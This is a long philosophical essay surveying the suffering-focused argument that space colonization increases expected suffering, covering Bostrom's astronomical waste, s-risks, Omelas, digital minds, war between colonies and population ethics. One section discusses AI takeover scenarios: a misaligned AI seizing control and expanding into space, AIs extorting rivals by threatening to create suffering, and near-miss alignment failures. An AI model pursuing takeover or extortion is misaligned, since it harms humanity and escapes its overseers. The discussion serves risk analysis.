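# The suffering-focused argument that space colonization increases expected suffering

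## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding, who write about the ethics of reducing suffering, argue that if humanity or its successors spread through space, total suffering will probably rise, perhaps by an enormous factor. In this debate, space colonization means large-scale, self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth by biological or digital beings, so a research outpost on Mars or a fleet of exploring probes would not count. The definition includes digital beings because digital minds, which run on computers, may be able to feel, and computers can operate in places where no animal could live.

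The claim is about suffering alone, so someone can accept it and still favor colonization because they think the resulting happiness would outweigh the suffering. Judging whether colonization would be bad on balance requires a further moral premise. In *My beliefs*, Pablo Stafforini gave a 99% chance that colonization would raise suffering above its earlier level, a figure he later withdrew, yet thought it quite unlikely that the future would hold more suffering than happiness. He was replying to Tomasik, whose phrase "net suffering" had puzzled him because it can mean either suffering minus happiness or suffering caused minus suffering prevented. Tomasik meant the second.

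### Astronomical waste

The argument makes most sense as a reply to a much more popular way of thinking about space. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by not having colonized the universe yet. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10¹³. A computer using the resources of one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer. That would be enough to simulate 10²⁵ people per star, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. Each century of delay therefore means losing around 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss still exceeds 10¹³ lives per second.

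Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should try to make sure that colonization happens at all, rather than hurry it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes very little of their potential value, whereas an existential risk (one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential) could eliminate all of it. On his figures, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. People now often use this reasoning to support longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most beings who will ever live may live then. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the term, people discussing longtermism usually use the phrase to mean the loss from failing to expand, while Bostrom's paper started from the loss caused by delay.

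Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, uses larger estimates from Bostrom's later writing that cover the whole accessible universe: at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, and 10⁶⁰ if human minds can run on computers. The second figure can be reconstructed from *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, which gives the available computing as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. At a century per life, that comes to 10⁶⁰ years. Even the biological estimate is far larger than the 10¹⁹ years of life that a population of ten billion on Earth would add up to over a billion years. The additional 26 orders of magnitude in the second estimate depend entirely on digital minds, and they matter morally only if such minds can feel.

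Tomasik and Vinding accept the scale but doubt an assumption that Bostrom describes as weak, that the lives would be worth living. He argues that people commonly think even present-day human lives are worthwhile, and that a civilization able to colonize the supercluster would likely also be able to provide at least minimally favorable conditions. But such a civilization might not provide them for every animal and every computational process that can feel. A population can also be happy on average and still contain an enormous amount of misery. Vinding imagines 10³² people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy. The remaining 10²⁴ people live lives full of extreme suffering.

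### Expected suffering, suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Nobody knows what a colonized universe would be like, so the argument concerns expected suffering, which is the sum of the suffering in each possible future weighted by that future's probability. Suppose a civilization that stays on its home planet is certain to contain 1 unit of suffering. If it expands, it has a 99% chance of abolishing suffering and a 1% chance of ending up with 1,000 units. The expected suffering from expanding is then 10 units, ten times that of staying home, even though expansion will almost certainly go well.

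Suffering-focused ethics is a broad family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Vinding credits Tomasik with coining the term. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) describe views as more or less suffering-focused. Negative utilitarianism, at the strict end, is the view that we should minimize suffering and give happiness either no weight or far less weight than suffering. Other views in the family combine a strong duty to reduce suffering with rights, personal virtues or respect for autonomy.

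An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. S-risks and existential risks don't always coincide. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor describe an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. This would be an s-risk by their definition, but it need not be an existential risk, because the civilization goes on flourishing by most people's standards.

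### How the argument developed

The main text is Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), which he began after a question from Rob Wiblin and revised until 2019. During the same years, he was debating utilitarians who wanted to protect humanity from extinction so that it could fill the cosmos. He disagreed with them about colonizing space but at first thought their work might do little harm, since preventing wars and pandemics could also make a future civilization more humane. In March 2013 he became less sure of this and worried that the movement against extinction risk might be causing astronomical amounts of suffering in expectation.

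A few months later, Tomasik (2013), in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, used a comparison with a well-known short story to present the case to a wider audience. Vinding then made the argument part of a general theory. In chapter 14 of his book, on reducing s-risks, he calls colonization "probably very bad in expectation" for views that give primary importance to reducing suffering. He estimates that the potential for suffering beyond Earth is more than ten million times greater than all the suffering Earth could contain in the future.

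Vinding's reasoning differs slightly from Tomasik's. Tomasik asks whether colonization is more likely to raise suffering or to lower it. Vinding argues from expected value, so his case requires only a non-negligible probability of astronomical suffering. He explicitly denies that such suffering must be close to the most likely outcome.

Vinding and Tomasik have both returned to the subject since. Vinding (2022), in *Far From Omelas*, starts from the suffering of humans and animals today and objects to extending similar conditions beyond Earth. Tomasik's later remarks concern his values more than his forecast. From 2013 he held that happiness had no intrinsic value; as of 2022 he gave it a tiny amount, but too little for even vast quantities of happiness to outweigh extreme suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering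 together with extinction and the failure to create positive value, partly because measures against one may make another more likely. A recent book, *The Case Against The Stars*, criticizes space colonization and is aimed at readers including longtermists and space governance researchers.

### The premises

Neither Tomasik nor Vinding sets the argument out in numbered steps, but the following reconstruction fits both.

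1. Large-scale expansion into space is feasible.
2. Expansion would greatly increase the number of minds and the amount of computing power.
3. Some share of those minds and computations would suffer.
4. The added suffering would exceed any suffering that expansion prevents.
5. So expansion would increase expected suffering.

Vinding expects civilization to expand into the rest of the solar system within a few centuries if technology keeps advancing at roughly the rate of the past two centuries. The argument doesn't depend on this forecast, because it claims only that suffering would increase if colonization happened. If large-scale settlement proves impossible, neither the suffering that Tomasik and Vinding fear from it nor the benefits that Bostrom hopes for would occur.

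Supporters of colonization can hardly dispute that it would increase the number of minds, since that growth is what attracts them. The growth would come from using more energy. Tomasik points out that life on a planet's surface captures a tiny fraction of the energy its star radiates, and that a civilization that harnessed more could run many orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does now.

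The claim that some of these minds would suffer seems modest, because it holds even if the share is tiny. Vinding thinks astronomical suffering requires only large-scale colonization and insufficient concern for suffering among the colonizers, and he cites factory farming as evidence that the second condition is not far-fetched. Possible sufferers include wild animals on newly habitable planets, simulated creatures, and suffering subroutines, which are processes inside a larger computation that might themselves suffer. These possibilities are largely unrelated, so the chance that at least one comes about may be fairly high even if each is improbable.

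The argument depends mostly on comparing the suffering colonization would add with the suffering it would prevent. Colonizers might do some good, for instance by finding planets full of suffering animals and helping them. Tomasik went through the ways colonization could reduce suffering and found that most have a counterpart that would increase it at least as much. For example, people who can reach a distant planet to help its animals can also bring animals to planets that have none. Even if every planet within reach held suffering wildlife and humanity's descendants were committed to relieving it, he would still expect total suffering to rise, because the computation powered by the stars would dwarf the biology it replaced. This assumes that suffering would not be exceedingly rare in such computation, a condition Tomasik states but nobody can yet check.

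The conclusion that colonization is bad also requires a moral premise, that avoiding the added suffering matters more than gaining whatever happiness and other goods come with it. A strict negative utilitarian accepts this premise. For people who weigh happiness against suffering, the answer depends on their exchange rate, which is the number of units of happiness they think it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering, and on the expected ratio, which is the expected amount of happiness in the future divided by the expected amount of suffering. If a colonized future has an expected ratio of 100, a person with an exchange rate of 10 should welcome it and a person with an exchange rate of 1,000 should not, even if they agree on all the facts. Some moralists reject such trade-offs entirely. Knutsson and Vinding cite a principle from Ohlsson (1979) that forbids benefiting people with acceptable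 lives when this means unbearable suffering for someone else, however large the benefits.

### The 70% estimate

Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that colonization by humans or post-humans would cause more suffering than it reduces. This is a personal judgment, not the result of a model, and he leaves out any bargains that people worried about suffering might strike with the colonizers. The estimate covers only suffering, not how likely colonization is to be bad on balance. In a footnote he adds that colonization would plausibly also increase happiness and some other positive values, and that some people feel these upsides counterbalance the risk.

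A 70% chance that suffering increases does not settle whether expected suffering rises, because that also depends on the size of the possible changes. If *I* is the average increase in the futures where suffering rises, and *D* is the average decrease in the futures where it falls, the expected change is 0.7 × *I* − 0.3 × *D*. If the two amounts are equal, expected suffering rises by 0.4 × *I*, and Tomasik once calculated it this way. But if *D* is more than about 2.3 times *I*, expected suffering falls, even though an increase is still the more likely result.

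Colonizers can prevent only suffering that would otherwise have existed. If the rest of the reachable universe is empty, that means suffering on Earth, which is small by cosmic standards, while the suffering that colonization could add is limited only by the resources of the stars. In that case the 70% figure hardly matters, because even a 5% probability of an increase could be enough to make expected suffering rise. But if extraterrestrials would otherwise fill the same region with suffering, humanity could prevent a great deal of it. Tomasik names this possibility as a main reason he remains unsure whether colonization would be good or bad.

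### Omelas

"The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a 1973 story by Ursula K. Le Guin, describes a beautiful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The child sits alone in a dark room, starving and covered in sores, and all the citizens know. In *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"*, a short philosophical introduction, Case (2022) takes the story to raise the question of when, if ever, it is right to sacrifice someone for the greater good.

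Tomasik argues that anyone who finds Omelas repugnant, for whatever reason, should reconsider supporting colonization. Some readers object that it is unfair for one person to suffer for everyone else's joy. Others think that no amount of joy could make up for such misery. Tomasik had neither reaction when he read the story in 2006. At the time, he thought that dwelling on the child neglected the scale of the happiness elsewhere in the city.

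He thinks the comparison makes colonization look better than it would be. Omelas has one victim, a child, and a whole city of happy people, whereas he expects a post-human future to contain far more suffering for each unit of happiness, with a nontrivial chance that suffering would predominate. Even a reader content to live in Omelas therefore has reason to doubt colonization. Vinding also contrasts Omelas with the present, in which suffering is widespread and, unlike the child's, serves no greater good.

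One objection is that the child's suffering is certain, while suffering in space is only probable. A future civilization could in principle eliminate all the suffering within its reach, and if it failed, that would be an accident. Tomasik replies that the citizens of Omelas do not want the child to suffer either, but they cannot have their paradise without it. He thinks colonizers likewise cannot settle space without a permanent risk of massive suffering.

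This reply deals well enough with intentions, and with so many minds involved, it looks very unlikely that none would suffer terribly. But it does not address another difference between the cases. In Omelas the misery produces the happiness, so freeing the child would end the paradise, whereas misery in space would mostly be a by-product that people could work to reduce while keeping the rest. An authority that controlled the whole expansion might even guarantee every mind a decent minimum. Tomasik answers that we can never make terrible outcomes improbable enough. That is a forecast about how well future agents will govern themselves and what they build, and Le Guin's story is not evidence for or against it.

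## How expansion could multiply suffering, with humans or AI in charge

Tomasik bases his forecast largely on how much energy a spacefaring civilization could use. Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and living things capture only a small part of that. A civilization that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could run vastly more computation than all the brains on Earth, and the galaxy has at least a hundred billion other stars. Tomasik therefore expects suffering to grow unless that computation contains exceedingly little suffering per unit.

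Total suffering equals the energy a civilization uses multiplied by the average suffering per unit of energy. If energy use grows two-billion-fold, total suffering rises unless the average falls by at least the same factor. Ordinary improvements in living conditions are unlikely to achieve that. But the average could fall to zero if digital computation cannot produce feelings, or if a civilization deliberately avoided building anything that could suffer.

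Vinding's two conditions for astronomical suffering fit this account because large-scale colonization supplies the energy, and too little concern for suffering keeps its density from falling. Neither condition requires cruelty, and in most of the routes he and Tomasik describe, suffering is a side effect of something colonizers want for other reasons.

### Wild animals and farms

Some people want to spread life for its own sake. Tomasik (2014) discusses Michael Mautner's "panbiotic ethics", which aims to maximize the amount of life in the galaxy, measured in kilogram-years. One method would be directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other planets with microbes. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that life on Earth might have started this way. They noted that a rocket moving at a thousandth of the speed of light could reach its target within 100 million years.

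Terraforming, or changing a planet's atmosphere and climate until it can support life, has more practical attractions. A thicker atmosphere on Mars would shield settlers from cosmic rays and reduce their need for pressure suits. Settlers might therefore start terraforming for their own safety and bring in animals much later.

On Earth, most sentient wild animals die young, often from hunger, disease or injury. A draft paper, *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, gives two reasons to expect the same elsewhere. Earth's biosphere is the only one we know, so we have no grounds to assume that a copy would contain less suffering. Pain also steers animals away from danger very effectively, so natural selection would probably favor it again. It is much less certain that seeded microbes would ever evolve into animals, since Earth had only microbes for most of its history. *To seed or not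 to seed* (Soryl and Sandberg, 2025) calls for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia until people can predict its long-term results, partly because seeding may be impossible to undo.

Colonists might also take animal farming with them. Vinding considers some form of factory farming in space a concrete possibility that we can't dismiss, given history and present practice, and *The Case Against The Stars* includes it among the risks to animals. It might be uneconomical at first, because animals turn only a small share of their feed into meat, a serious drawback in a sealed habitat where every calorie takes equipment to produce. This inefficiency would matter less on a terraformed planet with open land.

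Tomasik thinks digital minds will probably matter more than any of these animals. Terraforming would take at least thousands of years, and he expects digital intelligence long before that. He also thinks a civilization advanced enough to seed planets would probably send out self-replicating spacecraft as well.

### Simulations and suffering subroutines

With the computing power of whole stars, post-humans could simulate living things for many purposes. Tomasik imagines a superintelligence that estimates what kinds of aliens exist by simulating evolution on many kinds of planets. Biologists might simulate organisms that never existed. Others might build virtual wildernesses for pleasure, or games whose monsters have minds as complex as real animals' minds. Tomasik thinks a simulated animal with a sufficiently lifelike digital brain would consciously suffer when a simulated predator ate it.

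War planning could produce simulations too. Some game-playing programs choose a move by playing out many possible continuations and comparing the results. An AI facing a rival might do the same with battles, and accurate predictions might require detailed models of the minds involved. Tomasik expects better methods to replace today's search programs, but he doubts that planners will ever stop using some sort of simulation.

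Suffering subroutines would be harder to notice. A program trained by reinforcement learning adjusts its behavior in response to rewards and penalties. Tomasik suggests that some of these programs may be similar enough to the pain processes in our brains that we would say they suffer. If they did useful work, an advanced civilization might run them throughout a Matrioshka brain, a set of computers nested in shells around a star. But a penalty is just a number that changes what a program does, and nobody knows what else a program would need to feel anything. Subroutines are therefore the most uncertain of these routes to suffering, though they could also be the largest, because they might exist inside computations that nobody built to contain minds.

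In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median estimate was that digital minds would have the same collective capacity for welfare as a trillion humans ten years after the first digital mind was created. Respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would have positive welfare overall in the first decade, and a positive total could still include catastrophes for some digital minds.

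The treatment of AI systems would depend on whether people recognized them as sentient. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a future in which people wrongly assume that AI systems feel nothing and make billions or trillions of them work without rest. Developers might even design systems to suppress their own desires, removing one sign that something was wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists both digital labor and carelessly built simulations among possible s-risks.

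If a trillion humans' worth of digital minds can exist within ten years, a great deal of suffering might occur before anyone settles another planet. This supports the argument in *Thoughts on space colonisation* (2020) by Tobias Baumann, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, that the main concern is the technological capacity to create large amounts of suffering, rather than human population size or colonization. On this view, small colonies are not s-risks. A crewed base on Mars would matter less than a data center on Earth running huge numbers of suffering minds.

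Space colonization matters because it raises the limit on how much suffering could exist. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann said that expansion throughout the universe could multiply everything by a million or a billion. At that scale, today's forms of suffering would be enough for a disaster, even without new ones. He is fairly skeptical that large-scale colonization will happen, since Mars is a wasteland and people who want a refuge could build a bunker in Antarctica. He still takes the possibility seriously because so much would be at stake.

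### The chance that at least one route occurs

Vinding stresses that the routes to astronomical suffering are disjunctive, meaning that any one of them would be enough. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 3% probability, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Tomasik would add black swans, sources of suffering that nobody has thought of yet. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, cite research showing that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. People sometimes even judge it to be lower than the chance of one of those events alone.

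The 26% figure holds only if the routes are independent, which is doubtful. If digital minds cannot feel, simulations and subroutines are both ruled out as sources of suffering. If colonizers care a great deal about suffering, every route becomes less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that colonizers are indifferent to suffering, and each route has a 30% chance of occurring if they are and no chance otherwise. Each route still has an overall probability of 3%, but the chance of at least one falls to 0.1 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or just under 10%. If the routes were perfectly correlated, it would be 3%.

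Correlation weakens the claim about expected suffering much less. If each route would add *X* units of suffering, the ten together add 10 × 0.03 × *X*, or 0.3*X*, in expectation, whether or not they are correlated. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one disaster but makes several more likely to happen together. The amounts might not add up this way if the routes competed for the same energy. But if they do add up, Vinding's expected-value case does not need the routes to be uncorrelated. Dividing one scenario into ten smaller ones still does not show that the overall probability is more than negligible.

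### When AI runs the expansion

Tomasik allowed that human-level digital intelligence could take up to a few hundred years to develop. Some forecasters now expect it within a few years. If they are even roughly right, AI will be highly capable long before anyone could terraform Mars, and AI systems rather than people may direct any large expansion into space.

Discussions of this possibility often use the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik doubts that such an AI would reduce suffering, even though it would replace any alien wildlife with paperclips and have no interest in creating animals. An AI intelligent enough to take over from humanity would also do science, which could include experiments on sentient creatures. It would need robots to run its mines, factories and power stations, and scientists and engineers to design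 them, and some of these workers might be sentient. He allows that some AIs of this sort would cause less suffering than one with humane values, especially if their goal was to minimize something, such as cancer or death.

The workers would suffer only if the abilities they needed came with feelings. Tomasik thinks it moderately likely that consciousness tends to arise in intelligent beings, because it seems useful for planning and for modeling oneself. He concedes that he may be failing to imagine intelligence without it. An AI with no interest in feelings would have no reason either to include them in its workers or to leave them out.

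Althaus and Gloor argue that an AI with almost any goal might expand into space because doing so would give it control over the most resources. If it placed no value on avoiding suffering, it would create suffering minds whenever this gave it even a slight advantage. They compare this to natural selection, which doesn't aim to hurt animals yet has produced vast misery. They also worry that in a conflict between a compassionate side and an uncaring one, the uncaring side could extort the other by threatening to create suffering.

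AI might also prevent such outcomes. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017) discuss both possibilities in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. Gloor thinks AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is probably good even by the standards of suffering-focused ethics. An AI that cared about suffering might still run simulations and use robot workers, but it would accept some loss of efficiency to reduce the harm. For example, it might run fewer or less detailed simulations, or build workers that were happy most of the time.

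His reasoning also explains why extinction caused by AI differs from extinction caused by a pandemic. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no one from Earth to colonize space, but a misaligned AI that killed everyone could go on to colonize space itself. Preventing an AI takeover might therefore reduce suffering in space rather than make it possible.

Gloor's main reservation is about near misses, in which an AI with almost the right goals might create enormous numbers of minds under bad conditions. An AI with random goals would have no particular interest in minds. The near-miss AI's makers might give it a definition of suffering that ignored simple, insect-like digital minds, or tell it to create as many happy minds as possible but specify happiness incorrectly. Others could also threaten what an AI with humane values cares about. Gloor considers alignment work roughly neutral or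 slightly positive when researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive when they work hard to avoid them.

How much this work can achieve depends partly on how many AI systems shape the future. In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Gloor argues that smarter-than-human AI would plausibly be better than people at preserving its goals, which would make its original goals unusually important. Vinding published a point-by-point critique two years later, and in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* he also questions whether power will be concentrated in one or a few systems. He agrees with the economist Robin Hanson that AI growth is more likely to spread across something like an economy of machines. In that case, laws, institutions and shared values might influence more systems than the design of any single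 one.

Vinding also doubts that AI progress will be sudden, but his point about concentration does not depend on this, because many systems could grow quickly together. A future with many AIs is not obviously safer, however. Gloor suspects it may be especially likely to contain sentient subroutines, since each system would have to model its rivals and react to them under time pressure. Concern for suffering would also have to be widespread among the AIs, because one careful AI could not make the others careful.

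### War between colonies

The philosopher Émile Torres also argues against colonization on the grounds that it would lead to conflict, in a separate argument published in *Futures* in 2018 under the name Phil Torres. It draws on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government to keep the peace would fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) sets out Torres's reasons for thinking that no government could keep the peace in space: colonies would evolve into different species that might not understand one another, the distances would be too great for common institutions, and future weapons might be so destructive that deterrence would fail. Torres concluded that we should welcome any delay in colonizing space, and the longer the better.

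The political scientist Daniel Deudney similarly argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would significantly raise the probability of human extinction. If he is right, people with very different values have reason to oppose expansion. Vinding adds that expansion could increase expected suffering even while making extinction more likely, for instance by greatly worsening the futures in which humanity survives.

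But a higher risk of war does not necessarily mean more suffering. A long war among enormous populations would cause terrible suffering, as would the threats that rival AIs might make, but a war that killed everyone would prevent all later suffering. In one of Torres's scenarios, a colony of extreme negative utilitarians destroys all sentient life to end suffering, which would be a catastrophe by almost any standard.

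The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that aggression, territoriality and favoritism toward relatives come from natural selection. He argues that minds that copied themselves digitally and no longer depended on genes need not inherit these traits. Conflicts over goals and ideology might remain, but he thinks people who expect them to lead to constant war have to show why.

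This is a good objection to assuming that human psychology will stay the same in the distant future. It is a weaker reason to expect peace, because digital minds that copy themselves could still compete. Ćirković relies on competition elsewhere in the same paper, where he argues that an AI devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. Such competition selects for minds that expand, whether or not they are kind.

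Ćirković's practical objections are stronger. Torres treats all colonization alike, but messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and would take years or decades between nearby stars, a delay Ćirković compares to those in ancient empires. The problems Torres describes apply mainly to settlement across whole galaxies, where delays run to thousands or millions of years. Ćirković also calculates that a weapon able to scatter the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy, and would take tens of millions of years to work.

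It is also unclear why anyone would fight an interstellar war. Defenders would have a great advantage over an expedition from another star and could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them. An attacker could usually find undefended stars elsewhere. Danaher also thinks isolation would make conflict less likely, since colonies hundreds of light-years apart would have little to fight over. These points make a permanent war among human colonies look unlikely, but minds could still suffer inside a peaceful colony.

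Ćirković accuses Torres of bias for describing the agony that simulations might contain and saying nothing about the good. He says this good would outweigh the harm "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories". That cannot be right for a strict negative utilitarian, who gives happiness no weight. For everyone else, the good helps determine whether colonization would be worth the suffering, but not whether the suffering would grow.

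## Whether happiness could outweigh the added suffering

Anyone who gives happiness some weight has to compare it with the suffering. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, uses a test from David Althaus, under which the future is good in expectation if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than a person's exchange rate, meaning the units of happiness they think are needed to balance one unit of suffering. If the expected ratio is 20 to 1, the future is good in expectation by the standards of a person with an exchange rate of 10, but bad by those of a person with an exchange rate of 100.

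The ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is easy to misjudge because it depends mostly on the largest futures. For example, a coin toss might decide between a small civilization with 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and a vast one with a million units of each. The average of the two civilizations' ratios is about 500. But expected happiness is 500,500 units and expected suffering is about 500,000, so the ratio between them is barely above 1. The ratio could therefore be poor even if most futures would go well, if the largest ones would not.

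Althaus suggests finding your own exchange rate by imagining a new world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a kind, intelligent utopia. You then decide how many happy people the world would need before you were willing to create it. An answer of 10,000 means a rate of about 100 happy lives per miserable one. People who say no number would be enough have no finite exchange rate, so for them no forecast that includes extreme suffering can pass the test.

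Tomasik's forecasts are more favorable to colonization than his conclusions might suggest. In an exchange that followed his 2013 essay on Omelas, he accepted that expected happiness would exceed expected suffering by a factor of 2 to 50, using ordinary people's exchange rates between the two. But he called those rates insane, taking them to mean something like accepting a minute of medieval torture for a few days or weeks of good life. By his own rate, the future was almost certain to be negative in expectation.

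That estimate already uses units based on how ordinary people trade happiness against suffering, so any ratio above 1 is high enough for an ordinary person. If an ordinary person would want one week of good life in return for the minute of torture, someone who wanted 100 weeks, or nearly two years, would need a ratio of 100, and even the top of Tomasik's range would be too low.

Later he put the chance that human-inspired colonization would create more suffering than happiness at slightly under 50%, as measured by a typical classical utilitarian, who weighs the two equally. He started from 50% because it is unclear whether a random collection of minds would contain more suffering or more happiness. Widespread altruism or a fairly equal distribution of power could produce a surplus of happiness, while rule by a powerful few over a powerless many, which he noted was very common in the past,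 could produce a surplus of suffering. This near-even chance is compatible with a favorable expected ratio, because he thought a few extreme futures might dominate the total and that very good ones were plausibly more likely than very bad ones.

### The astronomical atrocity problem

Vinding challenges the test itself by imagining a population of 10³² people. About 100 million of them are extremely happy for each one who suffers extremely, so even someone with an exchange rate of ten million would have to approve of it. Yet 10²⁴ people would live in misery, a hundred trillion times the population of an Earth with ten billion people. Vinding calls the question of why benevolent agents would allow this "the problem of evil 2.0", after the original problem of why a benevolent God would allow the far smaller, but still large, amount of suffering on Earth.

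Vinding calls this the Astronomical Atrocity Problem in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*. He complains that William MacAskill, a philosopher and prominent longtermist, discusses the ethics of creating people without asking whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Vinding thinks the good things in life can be intrinsically great and still not justify an increase in extreme suffering.

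One reason for this is that the people who suffer are not the people who benefit. Unlike a patient who endures a painful operation for better health, the 10²⁴ miserable people get nothing from everyone else's joy. Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian, but he now objects that the view would in theory justify torturing one person if others gained enough happiness. Many non-utilitarians would agree, because they reject the idea that small benefits to many people can together justify a terrible harm to one.

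Their objection less clearly extends to colonization, where the misery would mostly be a by-product. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, finds that his discomfort about Omelas disappears if the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness does not depend on her. A strict ban on projects that foreseeably leave someone in misery would also forbid having children. A supporter of colonization might add that each person in Vinding's example runs only a one in 100 million risk of a terrible life, which many people would accept for the sake of a wonderful one. But that defense requires everyone to have had a chance at the wonderful life, and a farmed animal or a digital mind built for one unpleasant job would never have had that chance.

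Another ground is an asymmetry in the ethics of creating lives. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". If so, the happy majority in Vinding's population gives us no strong reason to create it, while the miserable minority gives us a strong reason not to. This view does not require utilitarianism. A common argument for neutrality is that people who never exist are not worse off for missing out on happiness. But by the same reasoning, they are not better off for escaping misery, so the asymmetry needs other support. Gottlieb thinks it implausible that happy new lives have no value. He argues that if they have even a moderate amount, the roughly 10¹⁵ future individuals he expects on a conservative estimate still put astronomical value at stake.

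One could also hold that happiness has diminishing returns. Suppose the value of happy lives grows only with the square root of their number, while the badness of miserable lives grows in direct proportion. A population with 10,000 miserable people and 10¹² happy ones contains a million units of good and 10,000 of bad. In Vinding's population, which has the same mixture, the 10³² happy lives contribute only 10¹⁶ units of good, against 10²⁴ of bad. A society that was well worth having would thus become terrible by growing. Non-utilitarians can accept this view too, but it oddly implies that the value of a happy life depends on how many others exist in galaxies that nobody will ever visit. Mogensen recalls Derek Parfit's objection to similar views, that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

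### Suffering that no happiness could outweigh

The most direct argument that happiness could not outweigh the added suffering appeals to a threshold of suffering beyond which no amount of happiness elsewhere can compensate. In a 2024 paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, Mogensen shows that such a threshold follows from principles that many people would find plausible. He aims to find out what we would have to give up to reject this conclusion, and does not endorse it himself.

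Two premises do most of the work.

- *The agony premise:* some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
- *The outweighing premise:* whatever number of good lives we add to the world, adding enough bad lives with them makes the world worse overall, even if each of those lives is only slightly bad.

Mogensen also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that these comparisons are transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that people who are the same in both populations make no difference to the ranking.

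The proof first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose it were no worse than some number *k* of them. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2*k* slightly bad lives, and ten billion would be no worse than ten billion times *k*, which contradicts the agony premise. Now take any population of happy people. By the outweighing premise, there is some number *n* of slightly bad lives such that adding them together with the happy people is worse than adding nobody. One tortured life is worse than those *n* lives, so adding the happy people with one tortured life instead is worse still. So no number of happy lives can compensate for one tortured life.

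This would count against colonization long before the number of victims reached 10²⁴. But it is only a claim about which populations are better, so a non-utilitarian could accept it and still think we have other reasons to keep humanity going. Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable helps very little, because a weaker conclusion still follows, that there is some larger number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness could compensate for. If that number is ten billion and we expect 10²⁸ future people, a figure Mogensen cites, each person's risk of a tortured life would have to be below one in 10¹⁸ to keep the expected number of victims under ten billion.

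Rejecting the agony premise means accepting that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Rejecting the outweighing premise means accepting that some lives are so good that creating them could justify any number of slightly bad ones. I expect many supporters of colonization would prefer one of these views to the threshold. Either view would block this proof that happiness cannot outweigh torture, without showing that it can.

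People who reject thresholds and add up happiness and suffering at a finite exchange rate face what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Their view implies that for any world of very happy people and no suffering, there is a better world in which a much larger number of people are tortured, provided that enough others have lives barely worth living. Raising the exchange rate from 10 to a million only increases the number of barely good lives required.

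### Ord's objections to negative utilitarianism

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord made an influential case against giving suffering this sort of priority. He distinguished several versions of the view and raised a different problem for each.

If only suffering counts, it makes no difference whether a utopia without suffering keeps its love and joy or declines until its people have only piped music and potatoes. If happiness counts but can never outweigh any suffering, we would have to reduce the utopia to that state to spare one person a pricked thumb. Vinding's example does not depend on either extreme view, since its victims suffer far worse than a pinprick.

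Ord's objection to thresholds is more relevant. If a scale of suffering runs from agony down to a pinprick in barely detectable steps, and each level is only finitely many times worse than the one below, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. So if happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough of it can outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a believer in thresholds has to accept a sudden jump somewhere, such as a barely detectable increase in pain that makes suffering infinitely worse. This is a good reason to doubt Mogensen's agony premise, which requires such a jump. Without one, however, enough trivial misery can be worse than ten billion lives of torture, and people will disagree about which is harder to believe.

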